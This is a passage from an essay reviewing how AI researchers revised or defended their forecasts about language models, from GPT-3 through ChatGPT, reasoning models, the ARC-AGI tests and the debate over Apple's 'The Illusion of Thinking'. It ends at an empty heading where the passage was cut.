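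Marcus thought the newer models were only better at matching patterns and still had no model of the world. If this implied a limit on the practical questions they could answer, the limit was higher than he and other critics in 2020 thought. Models in 2026 easily answer questions like those about the juice and the table, and some have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Their developers did not rely on text prediction alone, so the strongest form of the scaling hypothesis remains unproven.

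The warning that "you can never really trust what it says" has held up much better. Marcus and Davis quoted the colleague who ran their tests, who compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor faking whatever he doesn't know. Models in 2026 make far fewer mistakes, but they still sometimes invent a fact or a reference and present it as fluently as a true one.

Arithmetic by janus helps explain why unreliability persists. If a task takes 100 steps and a single wrong one ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never finish. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%, so a small improvement can look like a sudden new ability. But people then give the better model longer tasks, and over 1,000 steps even a model that is 99.9% accurate per step succeeds only 37% of the time.

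nostalgebraist replied with a suggestion about what was missing. A person thinking through a problem produces ideas, notices that one is bad and throws it away, whereas GPT-3 had to build on every word it had already written. nostalgebraist thought that a language model might work better inside a larger procedure that could check and reject its output, and expected little abstract reasoning from scale alone. The expectation was probably too pessimistic, but the diagnosis was good. Developers later made large gains by training models to write out their reasoning, test it and start again.

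### What the scaling side got wrong

In 2020 most people measured scale by the number of parameters. Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters would be useful, and guessed from the graphs that models would beat many language benchmarks by the time they had 10 trillion. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on only about 300 billion words and word fragments, fewer than two per parameter. In 2022 DeepMind showed that this was a poor use of computing power. Its model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, less than half as many as GPT-3, but trained on more than four times as much text and did better. Gwern accepted this and predicted that models of GPT-3's type would stop growing in parameters. More computing power still helped, but simply making the network bigger was not the best way to use it.

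Gwern also mistakenly wrote that GPT-3's loss was half of GPT-2's. He seems to have given GPT-2's loss in bits and GPT-3's in nats, a larger unit. In the same unit, the loss fell by only about a quarter. The correction helps his case, because a smaller improvement in prediction had produced the new abilities.

Gwern's 2022 forecasts had mixed results. He expected the largest vision systems to become resistant to images designed to fool them without further special effort, but noted in 2025 that this was still unproven. He did better on mathematics, where he suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden advance. The error he later called the most important was his prediction that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later.

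## ChatGPT and GPT-4: who changed their minds and who did not, 2022–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a descendant of GPT-3, further trained to hold a conversation, and anyone could use it for free. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March 2023. Over the next year, several researchers who had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away said publicly that they had been wrong, while others who had looked at the same systems kept their view.

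Language models improved a lot in a short time. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the 89.8% that counts as expert level, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, a D on his midterm exam, and bet that no AI would get an A by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later, and Caplan lost a public bet for the first time, as Aschenbrenner recounts in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, West (2023) found that GPT-3.5 showed close to a minimal understanding of Newton's laws on a standard test for students, while GPT-4's answers were nearly expert. Biever (2023) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes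 with either a person or a bot. Players recognised the bots only 60% of the time.

These results are evidence about what AI could already do. People also used them to revise their estimates of how soon AI would match human abilities in general and how dangerous it would be. Those are separate questions, and a researcher can be astonished by an exam score and still have good reason not to change either estimate.

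### Four public reversals

Douglas Hofstadter, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson all said in 2023 that they had changed their minds, but about different things.

| | Earlier expectation of human-level AI | Expectation in 2023 | View of the danger in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | hundreds of years | perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20, perhaps no idea | AI will soon eclipse humanity, and might destroy it |
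| Hinton | 30 to 50 years or more | 5 to 20 years, without much confidence | serious enough to leave Google and speak freely |
| Bengio | decades or even centuries | a few years or decades | serious enough to turn his research towards safety |
| Aaronson | possibly thousands of years | no date | about 2% for one kind of catastrophe |

Hofstadter, who had decided after Deep Blue that chess did not require thought, was still a severe critic of language models in June 2022, when he printed GPT-3's replies to nonsense questions in The Economist. One reply was that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. A year later he told Amy Jo Kim in the podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter* that his "whole intellectual edifice" was collapsing. He had learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error would ruin a program, and had thought it would take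 hundreds of years to make such rigid machines behave fluidly. He listed as evidence against this the defeats of human champions at chess and Go, then machine translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, and poetry.

Hofstadter also changed his mind about whether the machines' words meant anything. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had argued that symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the world. A program he wrote in the 1960s put random words into grammatical patterns, so its words tracked nothing. He now judged that ChatGPT's words mostly did track things, although it had also given him a false "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (4 is a counterexample). He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew how far down it these systems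 were.

He deserves credit for applying a standard he had published 44 years earlier, even though he hated the result. But the standard supports only his first step, because words can track the world very well without giving us much evidence about consciousness.

Hofstadter was most surprised that the networks are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through them in only one direction, because he had believed that deep thought needs loops. Readers of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post with excerpts from the interview, objected that a language model does have a loop, since each word it produces goes back into its input. One reader compared this to amnesia in which you forget all your thoughts whenever you speak and remember only your words. Another thought this exaggerated the forgetting, since the model can reuse its internal calculations for earlier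 words, which may take up gigabytes. If much of a language model's ability comes from this loop, Hofstadter gave up more of his old theory than he had to.

Hofstadter's reversal was also less sudden than it looked. Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, pointed out in a comment that Hofstadter had been expressing such fears in private for at least a decade. He had told Google engineers at a meeting in 2014 that he was terrified. An article Hofstadter published in The Atlantic at about the time of the interview was so different in tone that Gwern briefly wondered whether the interview was fake. So Hofstadter's public statements had probably overstated his confidence for years, and GPT-4 may have changed his beliefs less than it changed what he was willing to say. This makes it harder to judge people by their statements on record.

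He changed his view of the systems' abilities in proportion to the evidence, since they did what he had thought would remain impossible for centuries. His vague answer about timing was honest. He had much less evidence for his certainty that people would be eclipsed "and rightly so", which rested largely on the systems' speed and the amount of knowledge they held. In the same interview, he said they still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people.

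Hinton had spent decades trying to make neural networks more like the brain because he assumed the brain learned better. In interviews in the spring of 2023, he said that digital networks might already learn better than the brain. He reasoned that GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, and that identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then share everything they have learned, which people cannot do. Hofstadter recalled hearing Hinton say that he partly regretted his life's work, and that AI might be as important as the wheel.

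The comparison of knowledge is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than anyone could read and may have learned less from each page than a person would. The point about copies is better, but it was just as true of AlexNet. By 2023 Hinton had learned that the networks were good enough for the copying to matter, which is a sound reason to become more worried, even if the argument was available earlier.

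Bengio told a committee of the US Senate in July 2023 that he "and many others have been surprised by the giant leap". His concern about danger followed mainly from his new estimate of when AI would become smarter than people. Nobody knew how to make such a system reliably safe, and he had assumed that researchers would have decades to find out. People can become much more worried in this way without learning anything new about how the system would behave. The inference is valid but only as strong as the estimate of timing, and ChatGPT was weak evidence for any particular date. It could not reason reliably, and solving that problem might have taken two years or thirty. Bengio's estimated range included both.

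Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, publicly ridiculed the idea that AI threatened humanity. He argued that a wish to dominate does not come with intelligence, and that language models were nowhere near human level. A high exam score is evidence against only the second argument, because the first is about danger rather than ability.

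### Aaronson and the burden of proof

In a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009, Aaronson said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it might be thousands of years away. He said his "uncertainty was in the exponent". People who feared AI began to mock this statement in 2023, and Aaronson answered them that December in *On being wrong about AI*, where he wrote that he went over his mistake every day.

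He had thought he was being as uncertain as possible, but he concluded that he had mistakenly "placed the burden of proof only on those saying a dramatic change would happen". He decided that ignorance is never an excuse for guessing that everything will stay basically the same.

Some arithmetic makes the mistake clearer. Suppose someone spreads their belief evenly over the exponent, from 10<sup>0</sup> to 10<sup>4</sup> years, so that they consider a wait of 1 to 10 years as likely as one of 1,000 to 10,000. They should then give human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance within a hundred. Aaronson never specified such a range, but anyone who held this view in 2009 would have had a strong reason to prepare, even though they also thought human-level AI might take thousands of years.

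In his own defence, Aaronson said that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and had not foreseen how far enlarging neural networks would get. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle from which he should have predicted it. He had also changed his mind early, during the pandemic, and took a job at OpenAI to work on safety while people told him that GPT-3 was just a stochastic parrot. This is mostly a good defence. But he also recalled thinking in 2014 that one could build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this and assumed they had a good reason.

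He changed his view of the danger much less than his view of the timing. He joked that he had arrived at his figure of 2% by a "rigorous Bayesian methodology", taking the geometric mean of the 50% that seemed sane to his friends who feared AI and the 0.1% that might seem sane to his other friends:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

The figure covered only the classic scenario in which a superintelligent machine destroys humanity while pursuing some pointless goal. He thought it much more likely that AI would be one of several causes of a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. So the two camps that disliked his number were often arguing about a different event from the one he meant.

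The physicist Mark Srednicki replied that Aaronson's 2009 position was still correct, because nothing suggested that even human-level AI was close. Unlike most people who did not change their minds, he proposed a test, in which an AI would have to find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem from elementary facts alone. The theorem describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The restriction to elementary facts matters because mathematicians found such a proof in the 1940s, and an ordinary language model's training data will include it. AI systems have since proved conjectures that nobody had proved, which is arguably a harder test than his.

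### What learning theory seemed to rule out

Aaronson asked his readers whether in 2010 they had foreseen the boom and, if not, what they should have thought differently. Misha Belkin, who studies the mathematics of machine learning, answered, "Of course not." He wrote that researchers believed they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory suggested such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future".

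The theory concerned how well a program does on examples it has not seen. A model with enough adjustable parameters to memorise its training examples can get all of them right and still be useless on new ones, so the usual mathematical guarantees applied only to models that were simple compared with the amount of data. AlexNet had 50 times as many parameters as training images, far too many for the guarantees to apply. Many researchers had wrongly treated the lack of a guarantee as proof that a model would fail.

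Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, described the same mistake in a 2023 blog post, "We may be surprised again". He and others trained in this kind of theory had confidently explained why deep networks would not work well, but the networks kept working. The problem was more that their theorems didn't describe the networks people actually trained than that the theorems were false. Huszár noticed that he had similar theoretical reasons for doubting what a language model could learn from predicting text, and decided to trust them less. That seems a proportionate response, since such reasons had a poor record but might still be correct.

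Belkin concluded that the field had overestimated both its grasp of theory and the complexity of human intelligence. The first conclusion follows directly from the failed prediction, but the second also assumes that language models do roughly what brains do. Deep Blue had already shown that a machine can match people at chess using a very different method, so a simple method that writes good essays does not prove that people write them by a simple method.

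Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said he had felt conflicted about the futurist Ray Kurzweil for a decade. Kurzweil's forecasts seemed to him to assume little more than that some curves keep rising exponentially. But many of the forecasts had come true, and Kurzweil's record was better than Norvig's own. Norvig remained conflicted, but leaned more towards Kurzweil over time. This update is unusual because Norvig came to trust Kurzweil more while still finding his reasoning weak. Such an update makes sense if the forecaster's record is long enough and includes the misses. Aaronson was less impressed, because many of Kurzweil's forecasts seemed to him too precise to have come from any sound method.

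Ernest Davis, who tested GPT-3 with Gary Marcus, wrote that in 2010, 2016 and even 2019 he had not foreseen the boom. He called his record "dismal", and recalled predicting in about 1988 that nothing like YouTube would ever exist. He nevertheless put the chance that AI would be the main cause of an apocalypse in the next 200 years at under 1%, and added that his predictions clearly weren't worth much. Davis was admirably frank, but nothing in his reply suggests that he adjusted his estimate to account for his poor record. He should have, because someone who distrusts their own forecasts has a reason to move towards other people's, as Aaronson did with his average.

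### LeCun and the object on the table

In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will obviously move too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" trained on text was "never going to learn about this".

LeCun had a serious argument behind the example. People rarely write down what everyone knows, so text may leave out most of what there is to know about the physical world. Babies learn how objects behave mainly by watching. LeCun thought this explained why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a system that learned by trial and error without such knowledge would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times. He supported learning by prediction and called filling in missing parts "our best shot" at intelligence, but he wanted machines to do it with video. He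 had also been in the minority before, over convolutional networks, and had turned out to be right.

Others shared his view. *PIQA* (2019), a benchmark of everyday physical knowledge, was meant to support the position that learning about the world "from language alone, is limiting". Its creators warned that someone might match human scores by training heavily on similar questions, and that this would miss the point. The following year, GPT-3 scored about 83% without such training, compared with about 95% for people. Some of the questions may have leaked into its training text.

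Models soon handled LeCun's table example. Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues (2023), in *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research*, questioned ChatGPT about a vase on a table and got sensible answers. Aschenbrenner writes that GPT-4 reasons about such cases "with ease". The models are unlikely to have learned the answer from LeCun's interview, which explained the example, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both trained mostly on text written before September 2021.

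LeCun had wrongly inferred that because no text states this fact, no model could learn it from text. Many stories mention somebody carrying a tray into a room and someone else then taking a cup from it. A network that has learned that cups move with trays will predict the next words of such stories better, even if no author states the fact. Gwern had made the same argument in 2020, using ice cream and freezers as the example.

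The two works that report the successes also overstate their case. Joublin and colleagues, who worked at a Honda research institute, called the range of ChatGPT's abilities "a strong sign of approaching general intelligence", but they mostly showed single examples. They also repeated a claim that GPT-4 had up to 1,000 times as many parameters as its predecessor, which is almost certainly false. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, concluded that one should "never bet against deep learning". He supported this with a list of doubts that had proved wrong, which means little without a count of those that proved right.

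LeCun kept his general view but changed his examples. By June 2023, according to Citi Newsroom, he was pointing out that an AI system could pass the bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn in minutes. He made the same comparison in 2024, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, and asked what was missing from systems that could not learn to drive in 20 hours. In 2022 he had predicted that a model would fail to learn a fact, whereas loading a dishwasher requires perception and control of a body, so he could be right about the second after being wrong about the first. But he had derived both claims from the premise that text contains too little about the world, and the failure of his 2022 prediction should have made him less sure of that premise.

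He also put the premise into numbers, which Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* reports. A person would need 400,000 years to read the text that a large model trains on. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly one megabyte a second through the optic nerve:

16,000 × 3,600 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes

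LeCun rounds this to 10<sup>14</sup> bytes and concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child's view of a room may hardly change for an hour, whereas people usually write a sentence because they think it is worth telling someone. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data but still learn that objects on a table move with it.

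In January 2025, LeCun said there was "absolutely no way" that models of this type would reach human-level intelligence, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences in 2026, he said that learning from video had turned out to be much harder than learning from text. Later results may never settle his strongest claim, which was about systems trained only on text, because developers had begun training their main models, including GPT-4, on images as well.

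### Mitchell on what a test score means

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a former doctoral student of Hofstadter's, had heard about his fears for years but did not share them. In a July 2023 article in Science, she accepted that GPT-4 had passed many difficult exams but questioned what passing them meant.

We can infer that a person who passes the bar exam can do much of what lawyers do, because people who can answer such questions usually have many related skills, such as understanding a client's problem. Nobody had established that these skills go together in a language model. Its score may depend on having seen the questions, on an accidental cue in their wording, or on a skill that disappears when the wording changes. Mitchell tested the effect of rewording on a business-school exam question that ChatGPT had answered very well. She kept the underlying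 problem but changed the story around it, and ChatGPT answered poorly.

In a hostile summary of the article, Gwern wrote that Mitchell "explains away everything they do" as contamination, bad benchmarks, sloppy evaluation or shallow tricks. Each of these explanations can be checked, and Mitchell had checked one. But a critic with all four available will always find one that fits, and she did not say which result would satisfy her. Her single reworded question was also weak evidence, as single failures of GPT-3 had been.

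Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wrote that the exams were not in the training data, because the leading companies work hard to keep them out. He cited an analysis by Scale AI, which had written new questions to match an existing benchmark and found that the best models did about as well on them as on the originals. This is the right kind of check, but the benchmark consisted of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren, so the result doesn't help much in deciding whether a model that passes the bar exam can do a lawyer's work.

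West's physics results are similarly ambiguous. The test had been in wide use for three decades, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have been trained on discussions of it. Leaked answers alone don't easily explain why GPT-3.5 did so much worse, but a larger model may also memorize more of its training data. Caplan's exam was probably a fairer test, since it was one professor's midterm and not a famous questionnaire. GPT-4's result on it supports the view that the model could answer new questions in economics. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could do an economist's job, and Mitchell's caution on that point was justified.

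## Reasoning models: the ARC test and "The Illusion of Thinking", 2024–2026

The chatbots of 2023 began answering at once and could not take back anything they had written, the weakness that nostalgebraist had noticed in GPT-3. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model is a large language model trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. During this training, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums and coding exercises, and each time writes out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's connection strengths to make the kinds of working that led to right answers more likely. Models trained this way often abandon an approach that fails and start again.

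In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on ARC, a test designed in 2019 by François Chollet, a prominent critic of language models. Chollet acknowledged the result the same day. In June 2025, "The Illusion of Thinking", a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models failed completely on harder versions of some classic puzzles, and many readers concluded that the models did not really reason.

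### A test that memory should not pass

Melanie Mitchell had asked in 2023 whether a high exam score means the same for a model as for a person. François Chollet, a French software engineer then at Google, had already proposed an answer in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can raise a program's skill at almost any task by giving it more practice or building in more knowledge, so a high score may reflect only that practice or knowledge. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems become equally skilled at the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent. By this definition, AlphaGo Zero was not very intelligent, because although it played superb Go, it had practiced for 4.9 million games, many more than any person could play.

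*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence. But it accepts that efficiency is one sign of intelligence, which is all Chollet's test requires.

The test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. In one of the public training puzzles, green lines run across a black grid, and some of them form closed loops. The matching output grid is identical except that the black squares inside the loops are yellow. The solver sees several such pairs, then receives a new input grid and must produce the output square by square. Most people spot the rule quickly. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system gains little by remembering the answers to others.

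GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, a competition and foundation that Chollet co-founded. Years earlier, simple programs that tried one combination of basic operations after another had solved up to half the puzzles, so the low scores were good evidence that the language models of the time lacked something.

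### What Chollet said about o3

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, on 100 unpublished puzzles. OpenAI chose two settings, which differed in how many answers the model generated for each puzzle.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Answers generated per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

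These costs are later estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted the first published figure for the smaller setting, $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

Chollet's definition is mainly about knowledge and experience, so practice counts directly against o3, but a high price does not. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not been able to test a version without that training. The rules in the private puzzles were new to o3, but the format was familiar, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much that familiarity had helped.

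Chollet published his response on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced the result. He called it "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote that all intuitions about AI would need updating. He rejected the explanation that o3 had succeeded through brute force, and accepted that it could adapt to new tasks, which he had said language models could not do. He also wrote that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed on some very easy puzzles. Even at the larger setting, o3 left about 9% of the public puzzles unsolved.

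His explanation of the result was less careful. Chollet saw a language model as a store of small programs that it could fetch and apply but not combine into new ones. He had long argued that the best path to AGI was to use a neural network to guide a search for new programs. He now suggested that o3 did something similar, searching through possible chains of thought while another model evaluated them, somewhat as AlphaGo had searched through moves. He admitted that outsiders could "only speculate" about this. Yet he wrote that the result "proves that architecture is everything" and that the model relied on chains of thought written by people.

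A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as its ordinary model V3. DeepSeek had produced it by further training and used no such search. An experimental version had learned to reason without any human-written examples of reasoning. R1 showed that a network can become a reasoning model without a new architecture, but it did much worse than o3 on Chollet's puzzles, so it does not establish how o3 worked. Chollet had changed his mind about what the models could do, but he then gave his own theory more credit for their success than the evidence allowed. His narrower claim, that simply enlarging models like GPT-4 had not produced o3's scores, holds up better.

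### Whether the target moved

After o3's success, Chollet released a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and then another, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's list of announcements. Judging by the dates, this was mostly not the habit that people complain about as the AI effect. He announced ARC-AGI-2 in his response to o3 and said it had been in development since 2022. Based on early tests, he predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. In the same response, he mentioned a third test in a completely different format.

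Chollet's post put the sequels to the ARC test on record before any system had done well on them. Because it was published on the day of the o3 result, it doesn't show that he had planned them before he knew about that result. He also wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

ARC-AGI-2 remained hard for AI systems for less than two years. People could solve every puzzle, but the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization* reported that by December 2025 a company called Poetiq had reached about 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2. Its system had the model write a program for each puzzle, ran the program, and corrected it if it failed. This was much closer than o3 to what Chollet had meant by program search,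 because the system could check each program against the examples instead of using another model to evaluate it.

In 2024 ARC Prize promised to run its main competition until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%. Four teams passed that mark on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, and the foundation ended the competition in that format, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Test | Early score | High score |
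|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0%, GPT-3, 2020 | 87.5%, o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24%, best competition entry of 2025 | 91.25%, best competition entry of 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), standard conditions | 0.5%, best model at launch | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, conditions adapted to the model | not given | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on definitions of AGI, suggests that a test that uses one type of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. This objection is serious for the first two ARC tests, whose shared format developers could practise. It applies less to ARC-AGI-3, which has no fixed example pairs to learn from.

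### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games in which the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, an AI system beats it by needing no more actions on average than people do, on private games that the system is seeing for the first time. To set the human standard, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play, and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

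Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched, according to Buntz's R&D World article *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (2026). The next generation did no better in May 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Part of the problem was the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, a model could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could also keep its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. OpenAI stood to gain from this conclusion, but ARC Prize tested the same idea in September on the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's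 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that let the model keep its reasoning.

Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, including in TNW's own coverage. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, both on the standard harness. A commenter called intenex pointed to a scorecard note estimating that Sol would score about 30% with a better harness, so another fair comparison would be 99.9% against roughly 30%. The improvement is very large either way. A person playing a game remembers their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions of the human test, while the standard harness is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize now publishes results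 from both.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. It acknowledged that the leading models contradicted this expectation, and accepted that Astra had met the standard. It still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation had already said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

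In a February 2026 post, quoted by readers in the discussion that intenex started, Chollet had also forecast that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year". He added that scores would rise quickly if the big companies aimed at the test directly. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said after Astra's result that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI. He could have defended the original forecast, since Astra had mastered the games only with the adapter, but a rise from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months is still surprising. It is harder to say how much the result should change a forecast of AGI, because companies may have trained their models for this kind of game, and mastering one benchmark six months early is weak evidence about when something so much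 broader will arrive.

Gary Marcus interpreted the same result as support for his view, which he had argued for nearly a decade, that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. Astra's notes described each game in a compact code of its own, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and found the notes "extraordinarily vindicating". The notes are evidence that symbolic models are useful, but not yet that developers have to build in special parts to produce them. If Astra learned to write the notes through ordinary training, they count against that second claim. Marcus conceded that outsiders know little about how the system works, and said the key question was how robust the ability is outside such tests.

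### The Apple study

In June 2025, six months after o3's result, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and getting pairs of people across a river.

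"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote much less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. They also solved larger puzzles before failing, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero, and the paper concludes that they "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations". Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less working instead of more. Even giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse.

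The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credited the AI model Claude Opus with "the bulk of the writing". Lawsen later said it had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but its main objections do not depend on who wrote them.

One objection was that some answers were too long for the models to write. The models had to list every move, and could write at most about 64,000 tokens (words or word fragments). If a move takes about ten tokens, the answer for the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks needs some 330,000, so no model could have given it, even if it could work out every move. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models wrote it. A second objection was that the Apple team had marked the models wrong for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles that have no solution,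 those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The reply also pointed out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A river crossing takes fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi but can be harder, because most of the possible moves don't lead to a solution, while a simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi.

Marcus, who had asked whether "The Illusion of Thinking" was a knockout blow for language models, defended the paper. He noted that the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks takes only 255 moves, which fits well within the output limit, and that reasoning models made mistakes at about that size. Even ten disks would need only about 10,000 tokens for the final answer. He was right that the limit cannot explain all the failures. He also thought it damning that an expensive model could not reliably do what a few lines of ordinary code can.

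But a score can collapse without any sudden loss of ability, for the reason the researcher janus had given about long tasks. The Apple team counted a solution as correct only if every move was legal and the stack ended up in the right place, so one wrong move could make the whole solution fail. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve five disks about 73% of the time, seven disks 28% and ten disks 0.003%. Real models do not make errors this evenly and can sometimes correct them, so these figures are only an illustration. They do show why giving a model the procedure might not help much, since a model that has the right procedure can still make a mistake when applying it a thousand times.

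### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published in July 2025. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to avoid the problem of long answers, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When the researchers used only river crossing puzzles that have a solution, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. Marcus was therefore right about the Tower of Hanoi and Lawsen about the river crossing.

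Later that year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues, described a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave a small, ordinary language model the procedure, prompted it for one move at a time, and had several copies vote on each answer. The collapse disappeared when the system caught the errors, which is strong evidence that small errors had been accumulating. The result also supports the critics' more modest point, since the researchers had to build this system around the model to make it reliable.

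No one has seriously challenged the Apple team's findings that long reasoning wastes effort on easy puzzles and helps with medium ones. The finding that models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in one go also stands. But the river-crossing failures beyond five pairs came from an error in the test, and the other results did not justify the claim of a fundamental limit. By 2026 models often wrote code instead of carrying out long procedures themselves. When ARC Prize let Astra run programs while playing a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go.

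### What a failure could have shown

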